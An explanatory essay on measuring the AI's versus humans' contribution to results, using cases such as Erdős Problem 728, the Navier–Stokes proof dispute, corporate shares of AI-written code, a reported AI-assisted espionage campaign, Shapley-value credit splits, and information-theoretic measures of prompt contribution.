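# Measuring how much of a result an AI produced and how much came from the people helping it

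## What does it mean to say that an AI produced a result?

AI systems now produce proofs, programs, text and pictures, but people usually choose the task, write the instructions, pick the best attempt and fix the output. Measuring an AI's contribution means working out how much of the result came from the system and how much from those people. Safety evaluators, mathematicians, copyright offices and software buyers make some version of this judgement but count different things.

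An early test came in January 2026 with Erdős Problem 728, one of the hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The question is how far $a+b$ can exceed $n$ if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$ and $a$ and $b$ are each at least some fixed fraction of $n$. Here $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January. Barreto had obtained an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and used it as the basis for a run of Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

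It was unclear exactly what the proof had established, because the website that collects Erdős's problems stated this one vaguely. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, an entry in a library of formal problem statements, notes that the site's wording allowed a trivial solution. Participants in the site's forum concluded that Barreto had settled one reading of the question, classed that as a partial result, and agreed on the reading Erdős most likely intended. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. GPT-5.2 Pro's answer was yes, and the next day Aristotle produced a formal proof that, for any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$, infinitely many solutions have $a+b-n$ between $C_1 \log n$ and $C_2 \log n$.

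Some participants briefly believed that the second proof relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant it could not be called "autonomous". Barreto explained that nobody had supplied one, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched for this, so the proof kept the label. In public, Tao said more carefully that AI had solved the problem, in a form that the website's community had reconstructed, "more or less autonomously" after feedback on a first attempt.

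The forum would have disqualified the proof if a person had contributed an idea to the argument, but it accepted human help in specifying the statement to be proved. This is reasonable, since mathematicians do not normally credit the person who poses a question with the proof. However, the first run had proved a different statement, and it took people to notice the mismatch.

### The parts and the people

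The *outcome* is the finished thing under judgement, such as a proof or a working program, together with its grade. The *model* is the trained AI itself. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the usual formula, "agent = model + harness", and quotes a slogan from the software industry: "If you're not the model, you're the harness". Taken literally, the slogan would make Barreto part of the harness. It is clearer to keep that word for software and to use *human scaffolding* for everything people supply towards a particular outcome. (AI researchers often say "scaffold" when they mean the harness, which does not help.)

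Software can take over guidance that people would otherwise provide. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra, used through its ordinary web interface, needed many rounds of human guidance with the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. In a harness called Rethlas, where one agent writes a proof and a separate agent referees it, the same model produced a correct proof given only the conjecture's statement.

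Human scaffolding enters at six points, roughly in this order:

1. Choosing and stating the task. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, worked out the most sensible version of questions that Erdős had put ambiguously, as Quanta Magazine describes.
2. Prompting, or writing the instructions with which the AI starts. A prompt may contain the key idea of a proof or no mathematics at all. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, what OpenAI needed to add for its GPT-5.6 Sol model was an instruction not to give up.
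3. Intervening. An *intervention* is any message or action by a person after the AI has begun the task, such as Barreto's question of 5 January.
4. Selecting. *Curation* is a person's choice among the AI's attempts, or among the tasks it attempted. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, they came from about 4,000 attempted problems, by Liu's account.
5. Checking. Lean verifies the steps of a proof, but Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, point out that an accepted proof can still be a proof of the wrong statement, or of an old result. For Problem 728 a forum participant called KoishiChan searched the literature for an earlier solution and found none.
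6. Editing. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean proof. Sothanaphan then turned it into readable mathematics with ChatGPT, which wrote a large fraction of the words, and rewrote parts by hand.

The editing of Problem 728 came after the formal proof was complete, so it cannot have affected whether the problem was solved. But much of the quality of an essay or an illustration may come from editing.

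### Three questions under one name

People who ask whether an AI "really" did something may be asking about content, about necessity or about control.

The content question is how much of the output came from the AI. One way to measure this is the *information share*, the fraction of the output's information content that the human input accounts for. The forum's worry about a human observation was about content.

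The necessity question is whether the result would have existed without the person. Here the quantity of interest is a *counterfactual contribution*, the difference between the result with a given ingredient and the result without it:

$$\Delta = v(\text{with the ingredient}) - v(\text{without it}),$$

where $v$ is the grade. Researchers can estimate it by *ablation*, which means removing one ingredient and running the task again. (Turning such differences into percentages of credit is harder, because two ingredients can each be indispensable.)

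The control question is who decided what to aim at, which approach to take, and when to stop. Versions of this question arise in copyright law and in the *autonomy levels* that some researchers use to grade how far an AI worked without human direction.

Suppose the owner of a hair salon has a model write a booking program and dictates the programming language, the layout of each screen and the rule for late cancellations. The model writes all 4,000 lines. A colleague then gives the same model a one-sentence request for a booking program, and the second program passes the same tests. The AI produced nearly all of the content in the owner's program. The owner's instructions weren't necessary to pass the tests, but they gave the owner control over most of the decisions that a customer would notice. Whether the instructions were necessary also depends on what is tested. If the tests had included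 the salon's own cancellation rule, the colleague's program would probably have failed, and the owner's counterfactual contribution would have risen from zero to the whole result.

Credit for Problem 728 divides in a similar way. As far as anyone has shown, the AI systems came up with the argument, but people decided what it should prove. The proof of 6 January depended on the forum's restatement of the problem and on Barreto's follow-up.

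An evaluator also has to specify whether "without the person" means that nobody prompted the AI or only that this particular person didn't. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how an amateur named Price obtained a solution to another Erdős problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. There would have been no solution if nobody had sent a prompt, but if only Price hadn't, another subscriber might well have done so the following month.

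### Where scaffolding stops and training begins

Every model also depends on people who never heard of the task. Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the training data for mathematical AI includes theories that mathematicians have built and rebuilt over centuries. The definition above doesn't count this work as human scaffolding, because scaffolding is help towards a particular outcome, and work that a model absorbed in training is prior knowledge. If it did count, no AI result and few human results could be autonomous.

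Prior knowledge still needs measuring, because it varies a great deal from one result to the next. Liu notes that Erdős Problem 397, another January 2026 success, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 728 is less clear. Within days, the number theorist Carl Pomerance showed that the methods in one of his earlier papers also solve it, but Tao pointed out that the AI's proof was the first to address the problem explicitly.

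Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list human scaffolding and contamination (the presence of a solution, or much of one, in the training data) as separate defects in the public evidence. To address scaffolding, they run every model in the same published harness, on the same budget, with no human guidance. Because this doesn't prevent contamination, they also test only on problems that nobody has solved. They acknowledge that an open problem may still be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

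### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute in September 2026 involved both matters. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time, even though the motion starts smoothly and the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, had announced a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They had also relied heavily on AI models, including OpenAI's.

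According to Buckmaster, OpenAI first told the pair that its proof had needed "very little human input", but they learned on a call that a whole team had worked on the problem, had set the model easier problems first, and had used OpenAI's Codex tool to write the prompt that Buckmaster was shown. Hardly anyone else was trying to reach a singularity by way of a smooth force, and Buckmaster did not believe that a model would arrive at that approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained on the drafts and reports getting no answer, but stresses that this was not an accusation.

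OpenAI's own description, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), supports much of what Buckmaster says about the team. Staff launched the effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. They gave different variants of the problem to different groups of agents (copies of the model working together). When about 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem, staff moved agents over from other problems and prompted them with that solution. Later they had Codex collect the most useful insights from each group and shared them among the groups. The successful group of roughly 10,000 agents received such guidance and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

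This description also suggests how the route could have arisen without a leak. Two of the four official variants of the problem allow an outside force, and OpenAI assigned groups to those variants. The route may therefore have come from the task statement, which is human scaffolding.

On prior knowledge, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It adds that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* carries a firmer statement, in which OpenAI calls it impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system, even through training. The two statements are compatible, because the firmer one covers only two months and the collaboration went back about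 a year. Buckmaster dates the pair's breakthrough to 15 August, so the firmer statement, if accurate, excludes the drafts that mattered most. (The quarrel had a personal side as well. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives the account of the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who also apologised for one remark.)

Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the strategy of forcing a singularity, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Nobody disputes this. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

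No single experiment could measure both the steering by OpenAI's staff and the influence of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. To measure the steering, someone would have to rerun the same model with only the problem statement. The model would still know the pair's papers and anything it had absorbed from their drafts, so this rerun would not measure the influence of either. To measure that influence, someone would have to keep the steering the same and withhold the papers or the drafts from both the training data and the cached copy of the internet that the agents could read. Each run costs millions of dollars, so neither test is likely soon. Publishing the prompts and the agents' messages would cost far less and would at least show which ideas staff contributed.

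### Who needs to know

Evaluators who worry about dangerous autonomy, such as an AI that could carry out a cyberattack with nobody directing it, need to know whether the AI would have produced the result without people's help. If they worry about a malicious person using the AI, they need to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with an AI than without it.

Scientists assigning credit care about content and prior work. Jiang and colleagues argue that scientists should assess the whole workflow, using a record of the target statement, the model and its tools, the human interventions and the review history, because a finished proof shows none of these.

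Buyers get a model and perhaps a harness, but not the developer's research staff. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 hand-picked open problems, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. The lack of staff explains only part of the gap between these scores and the results in the September headlines, because the problems are among the hardest on Erdős's list and the budget was tiny compared with OpenAI's. Still, a customer with an ordinary budget and no mathematicians to help is in a position much closer to that test than to OpenAI's.

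## Can the credit be divided into percentages?

Buyers and investors usually hear about an AI's contribution as a percentage. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic has put AI's share of its own code above 80%, and AI's part in an espionage campaign at 80% to 90%. The meaning of each figure depends on what the company counted.

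### Shares of code

The percentage credited to AI depends heavily on how it is defined. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) reported that AI completed 50% of code characters. They divided the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed by hand, excluding copied and pasted characters.

*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures for the share of code characters that came from accepted AI suggestions at Google over the same four weeks of March 2025. The share was 70.6% when pasted text was left out of the total, and 28.7% when it was included, except for very long pastes and whole files. Google could therefore have truthfully reported either that AI wrote most of its code or that it wrote less than a third. The two figures imply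 that about 29% of the characters came from accepted suggestions, 12% from typing and 59% from pasting. A pasted line may be the engineer's own old code, a colleague's work or the output of a chatbot in another window, so crediting it to the engineer or the AI would be a guess.

The share can also rise without any improvement in the model. It rose by 41% in relative terms when the team changed how the editor stored and reused suggestions. Tabachnyk and colleagues call the share a "proxy" for productivity. For another feature, which edits code on request, they estimated the effect on output directly by comparing developers who adopted it with those who did not. Adoption raised the number of code changes a developer submitted per month by 17.5%. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that by October 2026 Pichai was saying the share of AI-written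 code was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead.

Anthropic measures Claude's share of its code by counting lines. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. The 80% figure is conservative because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated automatically.

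Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier made a looser claim. He called it "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90% of the code within the company, then narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer pressed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that the figure held for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged lines was more like 50%. In a survey by the company Sonar, cited by EconoTimes, developers and their managers estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. This is a different measure because it includes lines that a person wrote with significant help from AI.

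Even an exact count of lines would not measure how much more Anthropic gets done. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

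### Shares of a cyberattack

The espionage figure has a vaguer unit. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) states that a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude carry out 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations" independently. Anthropic inferred this from the tempo of the activity and the volume and patterns of requests, but did not define what counted as one operation. It put the human operators at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", a different quantity. In a shorter web version, Anthropic wrote that AI had performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign", with people needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points.

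The percentages also depend on the unit used. In one sequence described in the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. The person therefore contributed between 1% and 14% of the time but made 100% of the decisions to go ahead.

All of these counts start after the attackers had built the software framework that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told the news site CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* also quotes outside critics. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that nobody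 outside knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". The researcher Daniel Card, quoted in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called the affair "a marketing stunt".

Easterly's objection is the most useful one for measurement. If an ordinary scanner would have found the same weaknesses, Claude performed those operations but added little. Klein estimated that without Claude the work would have taken a team of about ten. That is only a judgement by someone at the company, but it is better evidence of the AI's importance than the 80 to 90 percent figure, because it compares the campaign with one that had no AI.

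### All of the engineering and two rejections

An AI can do almost all the work on a project that fails. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

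The agents searched the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened three times, to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft, but gave no guidance specific to either question. The AI's share was close to 100% when measured by lines of code, number of experiments or words of text.

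The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started from hypotheses much like the authors' early ideas, but discarded them after small, weak tests and did not find better ones. After a few signals failed, one agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, they saw most of the same failures.

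Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance either, although one of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts. The experiment doesn't show how much a researcher's judgement would have added, because nobody ran the same agents with a researcher steering them. A few sentences of advice on which experiment to run next might have contributed more to the result than most of the code, or might have made no difference.

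The same gap between volume and value appears in mathematics. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, point out that a short lemma can remove the main obstacle to a theorem, so its length doesn't indicate its importance. They argue that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning until someone specifies what is being measured, since the split differs for time, text, proof steps and originality. They also note that contributions can depend on each other, as when a person's reduction makes an AI's lemma possible and the lemma then makes the rest of the person's proof possible.

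### What each side adds

Comparing results with and without each contributor avoids the choice between lines, hours and operations. Suppose a programmer working alone can fix 10% of a set of difficult bugs within an hour, an AI working alone can fix 20%, and the two together can fix 70%. With $P$ for the person and $A$ for the AI, the scores in percentage points are

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(P)=10,\quad v(A)=20,\quad v(PA)=70.$$

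Adding the person to the AI raises the score by $70-20=50$ points. Adding the AI to the person raises it by $70-10=60$. These are the two counterfactual contributions, and they sum to 110, although there are only 70 points to share. The excess comes from the joint gain,

$$v(PA)-v(P)-v(A)+v(\varnothing)=70-10-20+0=40.$$

These 40 points exist only when the person and the AI are both present, so they belong to neither alone. Removing either one loses all 40, so each side's counterfactual contribution includes all of them.

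Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluations at Work* that, because of this sort of entanglement, evaluators cannot cleanly attribute joint performance to either party and should study the pair as one unit. The 40 points illustrate why. Evaluators can still measure how each side scores alone and how large the joint gain is.

### The Shapley value

Shares that add up to the total require a rule for dividing the joint gain. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. Each contributor's share is the amount the score rises when that contributor is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the contributors one at a time.

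With two contributors there are two orders. If the person comes first, the person adds 10 and the AI then adds 60. If the AI comes first, it adds 20 and the person then adds 50. The averages are

$$\phi_P=\tfrac12(10+50)=30,\qquad \phi_A=\tfrac12(20+60)=40.$$

The person gets 30 of the 70 points, or 43%, and the AI gets 40, or 57%. For a set $N$ of $n$ contributors, the credit of contributor $i$ is

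$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ runs over every group that does not include $i$, and $|S|$ is its number of members. The bracket is what $i$ adds to $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

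- Efficiency: the credits add up to the score of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every group containing neither of them get equal credit.
- Null player: a contributor who never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each contributor's credit is the sum of the credits under those two.

The bug-fixing case shows what each axiom does. The scores are the sum of three parts, one worth 10 whenever the person is present, one worth 20 whenever the AI is present, and one worth 40 only when both are. The AI is a null player in the part worth 10, so the person gets all of it, and the AI gets all of the part worth 20 for the same reason. The two are interchangeable in the part worth 40, so symmetry and efficiency give them 20 each. By additivity, the person gets $10+20=30$ in total and the AI gets $20+20=40$.

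So the experiment determines 30 of the 70 points, and the symmetry axiom divides the other 40. Without that axiom, the person's credit could be anything from 10 to 50 points, or 14% to 71% of the total, as long as neither side gets a negative share of the joint gain. Weighted versions of the Shapley value drop symmetry, but someone has to choose the weights.

### When each side is indispensable

Suppose each side alone scores 0 and the two together score 100. Each is necessary, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 100. The whole score is joint gain, and the Shapley value is 50 for each.

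The split would be 50 percent each even if the person had worked for a year and the AI for a minute, or the other way round, because the four scores don't record who did what. The equal split comes entirely from the symmetry axiom, which is a reasonable way to treat two contributors when the scores give no reason to favor either. It doesn't show that they did equal amounts of work or had equally good ideas.

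The split also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the contributors. Erdős Problem 728 needed a restatement by people, an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro and a formal proof from Aristotle. If every contributor was indispensable, people get half the credit for this proof when the two AI systems count as one contributor, and a third when they count separately.

### Which person, and compared with what?

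The scores for each side "alone" depend on decisions the evaluator makes before testing. In the table below, the pair's final score is always 70%, and only the comparison changes.

| Comparison | Person alone | AI alone | Joint gain | Person's Shapley value | AI's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| "AI alone" means that nobody even prompts it | 10 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
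| The person keeps ordinary debugging software | 40 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| The person is an expert | 60 | 20 | −10 | 55 | 15 |

In the original case, somebody hands the AI the bug report, and the evaluator treats this as part of the test. If the evaluator counts it as the person's contribution instead, the AI alone fixes nothing, and the person gets more credit than the AI. Letting the person keep ordinary software addresses Easterly's objection and cuts the AI's credit from 40 points to 25. The expert's row has a negative joint gain because the expert and the AI can each fix some of the same bugs, which the pair can fix only once. The AI's share of the credit falls from 57% to 21% because it has a better partner, even though its abilities and the pair's score haven't changed.

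Anthropic's staff poll illustrates the same problem with real numbers. Taken at face value, the median answer puts output at 1 without AI and 4 with it, so removing the AI would lose three quarters of the output. If Claude would have produced nothing useful without staff to direct it, removing the staff would lose all of it. The Shapley value would then give the staff 2.5 units and Claude 1.5, or 62.5% and 37.5%, even though Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged lines of code. That assumption probably understates what Claude can do alone, since it has run some research projects with little direction. But the poll did not measure this, so it cannot settle the split.

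Good measurements also take a lot of testing. If the evaluator estimates each of the three scores in the original case from 100 independent attempts, the person's Shapley value of 30 has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, and the joint gain of 40 has one of about 13. The number of conditions doubles with each added ingredient, so testing the model with the six kinds of human scaffolding would take $2^7=128$ combinations, although some make no sense, such as editing when there is no output to edit.

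### Percentages that hold up

A share of lines or characters is defensible if its publisher names the unit, the denominator, the period and the method of attribution. For example, AI suggestions supplied 28.7% of the characters that engineers typed, pasted or accepted in Google's internal editor over four weeks of March 2025, excluding the longest pastes. That evidence doesn't support the claim that AI wrote 29% of Google's code. Even a well-defined share of lines or characters measures only content, as does the information share.

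The most informative way to show how necessary each side was is to publish all three scores, which are 10% for the person alone, 20% for the AI alone, and 70% for both together. The evaluator needs to state who the person was, what tools each side had, what counted as the AI working alone, and how many attempts each score is based on. Readers can then divide the credit by whatever rule they like. The evaluator can also report that success falls by 86% without the AI and by 71% without the person, provided readers don't expect the two figures to add up to 100.

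Calculating a Shapley percentage requires all of that information, plus the list of contributors and the size of the joint gain. The split mostly reflects what was measured if the joint gain is small, but mostly reflects the symmetry axiom if the joint gain is most of the total. In the latter case, a range such as "14% to 71%" is less misleading than "43%".

None of these numbers measures control. The operators in the espionage campaign sent a tiny fraction of the commands but chose all of the targets, and averaging those two shares into one percentage would hide both facts.

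Tian and Narayanan would have researchers describe what each side did, naming the reduction, lemma or construction that came from the AI, instead of giving percentages. This is probably right for a single theorem. Success rates come from repeated attempts, and even good ones don't show whether the AI would have handled a particular bug by itself. For the Navier–Stokes proof, nobody has measured how often the agents would succeed without OpenAI's staff, or the staff without the agents, so any percentage of credit would be a guess.

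## How much of the result was already in the prompts?

Prompts are the easiest kind of human scaffolding to study because the software usually keeps a copy, and a researcher can change a sentence and run the AI again. How much a prompt appears to have contributed still depends on whether the researcher measures content, necessity or control.

### The information share

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure content. They start from the way a language model writes, which is one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text $y$ gives $p(y)$, the probability that the model would have written exactly that text. The text's *self-information* is

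$$I(y)=-\log_2 p(y).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A text with a probability of one half carries one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another, so less predictable text carries more bits.

The next step is to give the model the person's prompt $x$ and calculate the probability of the same text again. This gives the *conditional self-information*, which is the surprise that remains once the model has the prompt:

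$$I(y\mid x)=-\log_2 p(y\mid x).$$

The difference, $I(x;y)=I(y)-I(y\mid x)$, is the information that the prompt accounts for. Dividing it by the total gives the information share:

$$\varphi=\frac{I(x;y)}{I(y)}.$$

Suppose a shopkeeper has a model write a product description. The description carries 400 bits without a prompt and 300 bits with the shopkeeper's prompt. The prompt accounts for 100 bits, so $\varphi=100/400=25\%$, and it made this exact description $2^{100}$ times more probable. The other 300 bits are choices that the prompt left open, such as the wording and the order of the sentences. An unrelated prompt would score about 0%, and a prompt that contained the finished description and told the model to repeat it would score close to 100%.

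### How well the measure matches people's judgement

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of scientific paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had models write new versions from four levels of human input. At the highest level, the model received the whole text and only polished it. Below that, it received a summary, then just the title, and finally a subject of a few words. (They left out the last level for poems, whose titles are already short.) For both models in the main test, Llama-3 and Mixtral, $\varphi$ fell with each reduction in human input, in every kind of text.

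That result is reassuring but close to guaranteed, since a model can easily predict a polished version of an article it has just been given. The comparison with human judgement is more informative. Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of outputs with their prompts and chose the output in each pair with the higher human contribution. The majority agreed with $\varphi$ on 95.93% of the pairs.

Two features of the test made agreement easier. Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose measured shares differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The annotators' screens also defined human contribution as the information in the human input relative to the total information in the output, which is $\varphi$ in words. The 95.93% is therefore good evidence that the formula captures this definition, but not that people would choose the definition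 themselves.

The formula needs the model's probabilities, which companies often keep private. Xie and colleagues therefore used Llama-3 or a Mistral model as a surrogate to calculate $\varphi$ for text that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models had written. The scores still ranked the levels of human input correctly. They also applied Llama-3 to real ChatGPT conversations, where one request to edit a text scored 92.86% and one request for creative writing scored 16.14%.

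The share $\varphi$ can change even when the person's contribution stays the same. Asking for a longer article under the same title lowers $\varphi$ because the total grows. Raising the model's temperature setting, which makes its choices more random, also lowers $\varphi$. Attempts to inflate the score by telling the model to use rare words or mimic human writing had little effect.

### Estimating the share without the prompt

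A teacher or an editor often has only the finished text. For such cases Xie and colleagues estimate the smallest human share that could plausibly have led to it. They assume that a model rarely writes text it finds very surprising given its prompt, so they put a cap of $c$ bits per token on the surprise that remains. For a text of $N$ tokens, $I(y\mid x)$ is then at most $cN$, and the smallest share is

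$$\hat\varphi=\frac{I(y)-cN}{I(y)}=1-\frac{c}{I(y)/N}.$$

If the shopkeeper's description is 400 tokens long and the cap is 0.8 bits per token, the model can account for at most 320 of the 400 bits. So the minimum human share is 20%, a little below the true 25%. Xie and colleagues set their caps from the model's answers to 2,500 real prompts. The estimate agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs, even though it never uses the prompt.

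The last form of the equation shows that, once the cap is fixed, the estimate depends only on $I(y)/N$, the text's average surprise per token. The estimate therefore also works as a detector of AI writing. On four test collections, a random human text scored higher than a random AI text between 96% and 99% of the time. But this dependence on surprise also makes the estimate unsuitable for judging a discovery. If an AI found an unexpected proof with no help, the text would be surprising, and the formula would wrongly credit that surprise to a human.

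Xie and colleagues' method covers only text. They warn that people may also contribute by editing, selecting and arranging AI output, which could matter for copyright. They also caution against equating an informational contribution with creativity or originality, and they leave the effectiveness of prompts for later work.

### A hint worth 1%

Evaluators of AI capability need to know about effectiveness, and $\varphi$ can be a badly misleading measure of it. Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a model that hasn't seen the question finds every number equally likely, the right answer carries about 10 bits. A strong model that has read the question gives the right answer every time, so no surprise remains and $\varphi$ is 100%. A weaker model that gets it right one time in eight has 3 bits of surprise left, so $\varphi$ is 70%, even though the person typed the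 same question to both. By this measure the strong model contributed nothing because its answer followed from the question, but working out that answer was the whole task.

Hints cause the opposite error, because their information share can understate how much they helped. Suppose a proof's text carries 6,000 bits, and one sentence in the prompt suggests a substitution. The sentence removes 60 of those bits, so its information share is 1%. But the AI succeeds in 12 of 20 runs with the sentence and 0 of 20 without it, so the sentence's counterfactual contribution is 60 percentage points, the AI's entire success rate.

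These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. Most of the bits in a proof specify wording, notation and routine steps, and choosing the right approach takes very few. If an AI would find the approach once in a million runs, a hint that raises the rate to 60% needs to supply only $\log_2(600{,}000)\approx19$ bits, provided that it changes only the choice of approach. That is about 0.3% of a 6,000-bit proof.

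A large share can equally go with no effect on success, as with the salon owner's detailed screen layouts.

Experiments with partial solutions also suggest that which step a hint contains matters more than how long the hint is. *Hint Tuning* (2026) describes giving a model increasing numbers of steps from a worked chain of reasoning. The model solved between 36% and 50% of the problems without a hint. On 68% to 75% of problems, success did not consistently rise with the number of steps, and an extra step could distract the model and turn a success into a failure. The decisive steps were mostly among the first 25.

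### Swapping prompts and models

If the same prompts can run on two models, researchers can change the prompt and the model separately. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) did this with two older OpenAI image models, DALL-E 2 and its successor DALL-E 3. They wanted to know how much of the gain from an upgrade comes from the better model and how much from people learning to write better prompts for it.

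The first experiment ran in December 2023, with 1,893 people in the final sample. Each person saw a target picture and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts that would reproduce it. The researchers assigned the models at random and did not tell people which one they had. To score a prompt, they generated ten images from it, measured each image's similarity to the target with a neural network called CLIP, and averaged the results.

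People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3, which raised the score by 0.0084. This is the gain from the model alone, and it comes to 51% of the total. They attributed another 48% to the prompts, because the DALL-E 3 group's prompts did better still on the same model. (Rounding accounts for the missing 1%.)

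In mid-2025 they repeated the study with 1,857 people and a more open task, designing a logo from a short brief. The model accounted for 92.7% of the gain and the prompts for 7.2%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that prompts matter much more when there is a fixed target.

The team also ran the newer prompts on the older model, and the results change how the first split looks. The table shows how much each pairing of prompts and model gained over the old prompts on the old model.

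| Task | Old prompts, new model | New prompts, old model | New prompts, new model | Prompts' share if the model changes first | Prompts' share if the prompts change first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a picture | +0.0084 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 | 48% | 12% |
| Designing a logo | +0.748 | −0.0125 | +0.8075 | 7% | −2% |

Jahani and colleagues change the model first, which is the natural order for a company about to upgrade. If the prompts change first, their share of the picture-copying gain falls from 48% to 12%, because the better prompts add almost nothing without DALL-E 3. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the prompts about 30%. For the logos, the order hardly matters because combining the two changes adds almost no extra gain.

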